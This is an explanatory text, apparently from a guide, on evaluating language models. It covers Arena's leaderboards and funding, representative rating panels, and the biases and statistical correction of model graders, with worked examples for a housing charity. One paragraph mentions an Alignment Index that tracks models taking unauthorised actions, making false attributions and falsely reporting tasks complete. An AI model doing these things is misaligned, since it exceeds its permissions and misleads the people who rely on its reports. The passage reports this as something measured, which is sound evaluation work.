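Arena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and another $200 million in October at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its annualized revenue grew from $30 million to over $100 million in the same year. This revenue comes from a paid evaluation service, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar*. Arena launched the service in September 2025 for AI developers and other businesses. The company works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, among other organisations, according to the press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation*.

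Arena earns money from companies whose products it ranks. That isn't evidence that it favours them, and its customers would have little use for a ranking that people no longer trusted. But its decisions about sampling, retiring and privately testing models affect those customers, so outsiders have good reason to want records of those decisions. Arena has published its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation but not the unpublished votes.

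The company also ranks models using measures other than votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, uses signs of success or failure in real working sessions, such as whether users download the files or have to correct the model. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorised actions, false attributions and false reports that a task is complete. One of these measures scored how quickly a model recovered from its errors on the command line, so a model that made no errors got no credit. Arena replaced it in October, and many models changed rank.

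Other organisations have copied the voting format for specialised work. *DSArena* (2026) applies it to complete data-analysis reports, and mentions earlier versions for code completion and scientific questions. Design Arena, which Sacra says had about 5.3 million users in August 2026, also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Specialised prompts clarify what a rating measures but don't make voters more careful.

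For its HUMAINE leaderboard, Prolific, a company that finds participants for research, recruited more than 20,000 people in the US and UK of different ages, ethnicities and political views, and weighted their judgments to match the population. Age was the biggest source of disagreement about which models were best. A single ranking from self-selected voters hides such differences, and collecting more votes from the same kind of visitor wouldn't reveal them. However, a representative panel costs more per vote, and its members can be just as poor at spotting factual errors as self-selected voters.

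## Extending human ratings with model graders

Because expert ratings are expensive, evaluators often have a language model, called a model grader, judge all the outputs, while people rate only a small sample. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) helped establish the practice for open-ended questions, where older metrics that count the words shared with a reference answer don't work.

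Model graders make systematic mistakes that don't go away when they grade more outputs. An evaluator can use a sample of human ratings to estimate and correct for these mistakes, but this saves less human work than one might expect from the high agreement between graders and people.

### Setting up the grading

Suppose the housing charity has 5,000 replies from one model, and its advisers have time to rate 200. It could proceed as follows:

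1. Write grading instructions that define a pass, and try them on a few replies that it then sets aside.
2. Have the grader mark all 5,000 replies.
3. Draw 200 of them at random, and have advisers rate these without seeing the grader's verdicts.
4. Calculate the average difference between the advisers' verdicts and the grader's on those 200, and adjust the grader's overall pass rate by that amount.

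The charity shouldn't reuse the trial replies in step 3, because it has adjusted the instructions to suit them. Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that grading tools rarely keep the two sets of replies apart. The charity should also use the same version of the grader throughout, since a different one may be stricter or more lenient.

### Order and length

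When graders compare two answers, the order can change the result. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) describes a test in which four graders each judged 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, GPT-OSS-120b chose a different summary after the order was swapped in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%.

Answer order affects some recent graders less. In one test in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), changing the order moved GPT-5.5's verdicts by only 2.7 percentage points. Other graders in that study correctly called identical plain answers a tie, but order affected their verdicts when one answer displayed citations. Testing a grader on identical answers can therefore miss an order effect.

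Verdicts that change with the order are also less accurate. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four graders matched the reference verdict on 60% to 69% of the pairs where order made no difference, but on only 47% to 51% of the others, about the same as chance. Evaluators can run every comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. Scoring answers separately doesn't fully avoid the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that order effects within rubrics changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts.

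Length also influences model graders more than it does people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that graders' ratings of a reply's verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with its actual length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. That doesn't prove graders reward length, but *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of the four graders it examined.

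### Favouring related models

Model graders tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight showed this bias, including those with some of the weakest answers. Six of the models had similar average ranks, so a shift of this size could change their order.

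A model might prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so the comparison with other graders is important. Hiding the models' names is unlikely to remove the bias, since knowing who wrote the answers didn't explain it.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that graders also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. Using a panel of graders from several companies can dilute any one grader's bias, but it doesn't remove biases they share, such as a preference for long answers.

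### Preference leakage

A grader may also favour another company's model if that model learned from the grader's outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use that term for scores inflated because the grader is related to the model that generated the training data.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, called a student, on each set of answers, then had the original three models compare the students. To measure leakage, they compared the win rate a grader gave its own student with the average of that rate and the rate a rival grader gave the same student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 62% and Gemini gives the same student 38%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate exceeds it by 12/50, or 24%. The leakage score for the two graders averages this excess over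 their two students.

The table shows scores for student models based on Mistral-7B. GPT and Gemini models were the data generators and graders, except in the second row, where the generators were models fine-tuned on GPT and Gemini answers.

| Relation between data generator and grader | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator fine-tuned on the grader's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
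| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The effect isn't universal, as scores for GPT-4o paired with Llama 3.3 were close to zero. The students were also small models trained only on one model's answers, whereas a frontier developer mixes data from many sources. Leakage fell as Li and colleagues replaced more of these answers with other data, but they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

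Graders did no better than chance when asked to recognise their own students' answers. But a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. The students had evidently picked up a recognisable style. In one comparison, rewriting the answers to remove that style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

A model grader may favour models trained on its own outputs or those of a related model, a bias called preference leakage. For example, a GPT grader might favour Grok, which xAI trained partly on outputs from OpenAI's models. To avoid this bias, an evaluator has to know which models generated the tested model's training data, but OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't name the third-party models used. Keeping test questions private stops them from leaking into training data but doesn't prevent biased grading. Human ratings of the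 tested model's own outputs can correct the bias even if the evaluator doesn't know its cause.

### The prediction-powered estimate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide a general way to make this correction, based on an older technique from survey sampling. Let Y be a person's verdict on an output and f the grader's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Because Y = f + (Y − f), the average human verdict equals the average grader verdict plus the average difference between them. The evaluator estimates the first average from all N outputs and the second from the n outputs that people rated:

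estimate = (mean of f over N outputs) + (mean of Y − f over n rated outputs).

If the grader is too lenient, the second term is negative and lowers the estimate. The correction is right on average however biased the grader is. The variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

The formula is for two samples that don't overlap. The charity's 200 rated replies are among the 5,000, but they make up only 4% of that total, so the overlap has little effect.

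Suppose the grader passes 72% of the 5,000 replies. On the 200 that the advisers rated, their pass rate is 6 points lower than the grader's, and the two disagree on 15% of replies. The estimate is 72 − 6 = 66%. For the standard error:

- Var(f) = 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016, which divided by 5,000 is 0.00004.
- Y − f is either 1 or −1 on 15% of replies and 0 on the rest, so Var(Y − f) = 0.15 − 0.06² = 0.1464, which divided by 200 is 0.00073.
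- The total is 0.00077, and its square root is 0.028, or 2.8 points.

If the grader also passed 72% of the 200, the advisers passed 66% of them. Their ratings alone would give a standard error of √(0.66 × 0.34 / 200), or about 3.3 points. Without the grader, they would have to rate about 290 replies to reach 2.8 points, about 90 more than with it.

Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample. Using the model to grade a million replies would barely reduce it, while doubling the number of human ratings would cut the standard error to about 2 points.

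The grader's verdicts alone look far more precise than this. Their standard error is 0.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 73% and excludes the corrected estimate of 66%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) reports the same problem in machine translation. With one language-model grader, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. After correction, they did so close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

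### When the correction fails

The replies that people rate have to be chosen at random. In the charity's example, the grader fails 28% of replies, and advisers would pass about a sixth of those. If advisers checked only the failed replies, they would find these mistakes but miss every reply the grader had wrongly passed. The correction would then be +16 points instead of −6, giving an estimate of 88%.

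Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?* suggests having people rate the cases where graders disagree. This is a good way to find mistakes, but the charity couldn't treat those ratings as a random sample. Leaderboards that choose the next comparison based on earlier votes have a similar problem. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such corrections assume a fixed sampling plan, and proposes one that doesn't.

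A poor grader can make the corrected estimate less precise than human ratings alone. In the charity's example, this happens when the grader and advisers disagree on more than about 22% of replies. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the grader's verdicts by a weight, λ, in both parts of the estimate. The estimate uses only the human ratings when λ = 0 and equals the ordinary corrected estimate when λ = 1. The best weight in the charity's example is about 0.67, which lowers the standard error from 2.8 to 2.6 points. For a useless grader, the best weight is zero and the grader adds no precision.

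The evaluator also needs human ratings for every model in a comparison. If a grader scores one model 6 points too high and another 10 points too high, applying the first correction to both leaves the second model's score 4 points too high.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how serious this can be when the correction uses the grader's error rates instead of the average difference. Fiedler measured grader quality as the share of correct answers the grader passed plus the share of wrong answers it failed, minus 1, so a perfect grader scores 1 and guessing scores 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading a Qwen model and 0.09 when grading a Gemma model. In one biology comparison, using the grader's error rates on one model's answers to correct the results for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

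Even with a valid sample, the correction adjusts the grader's scores to match the raters' scores, including their mistakes. If advisers miss a wrong notice period, the corrected score won't reflect that error either.

### The limit for strong models

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that a grader can save. If ρ is the correlation between the human and grader verdicts, then even with unlimited grading, n human ratings can be worth at most

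n / (1 − ρ²).

In the charity's example, ρ² is 0.43, so 200 ratings are worth at most about 350.

They then proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the grader's agreement with the human verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's true score. In that case, a grader can at most double the value of the human ratings. This limit matters most for new frontier models, which may be as good as or better than any available grader.

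The actual gain can be much smaller. Suppose people and a grader each pass 90% of a model's outputs and agree on 90% of them. The grader then catches only half of the model's failures, and ρ² is about 0.2, so adding the grader to 200 human ratings gives at most the precision of 250 human ratings. A grader that passes everything would also agree with people 90% of the time but provide no information.

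A weak grader can even rank strong models in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose it grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and the tested models correctly answer every question that it does. The grader then marks a model wrong whenever the model correctly answers a question the grader got wrong, so more accurate models score lower.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU and MT-bench. The best possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit assumes that human ratings come from a simple random sample and that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Model graders can save more human ratings when judging is easier, for example when an expert has already written a detailed rubric.

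### How well graders agree with experts

Some recent model graders agree with experts about as much as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), which uses rubrics for legal and financial work, the two best graders had an average kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.60 with experts, compared with 0.59 between experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with theirs, compared with 0.57 between the experts and 0.43 for the weakest grader. Soundness was the only quality on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other, and it was also the quality the experts disagreed about most.

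A grader can more easily match the level of agreement between experts when the experts often disagree. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two experts who rated AI agents' plans for experiments had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, but only 0.41 and 0.54 with the grader. The study covered 60 cases and the intervals overlapped, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Measured agreement also depends on how researchers combine expert ratings. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 between graders and the average of two experts on emotional support, but warns that averaging raises the figure by removing some of the experts' individual variation.

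The alternative to a model grader may be a crowd worker, who is cheaper than an expert. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two graders agreed with experts much more than crowd workers did on the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries. On fluency, both the graders and crowd workers agreed with experts less than chance would predict.

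Even when agreement is high, a few errors that all favour one model can create a false difference, so it isn't safe to compare models on a grader's scores alone. Arawjo found in simulations that, for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

The squared correlation is more useful for deciding whether to use a grader, because it is roughly the share of human ratings that the grader can save. Arawjo recommends at least 0.4 and considers a grader below 0.2 too poor to use. Astra's correlation of 0.59 has a square of 0.35, which would save about a third of the ratings if the correlation holds for the evaluator's own task. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68% of human votes from Arena, excluding ties. If wins and losses are equally common and the grader's errors are balanced, the correlation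 is 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36, and its square is only 0.13.
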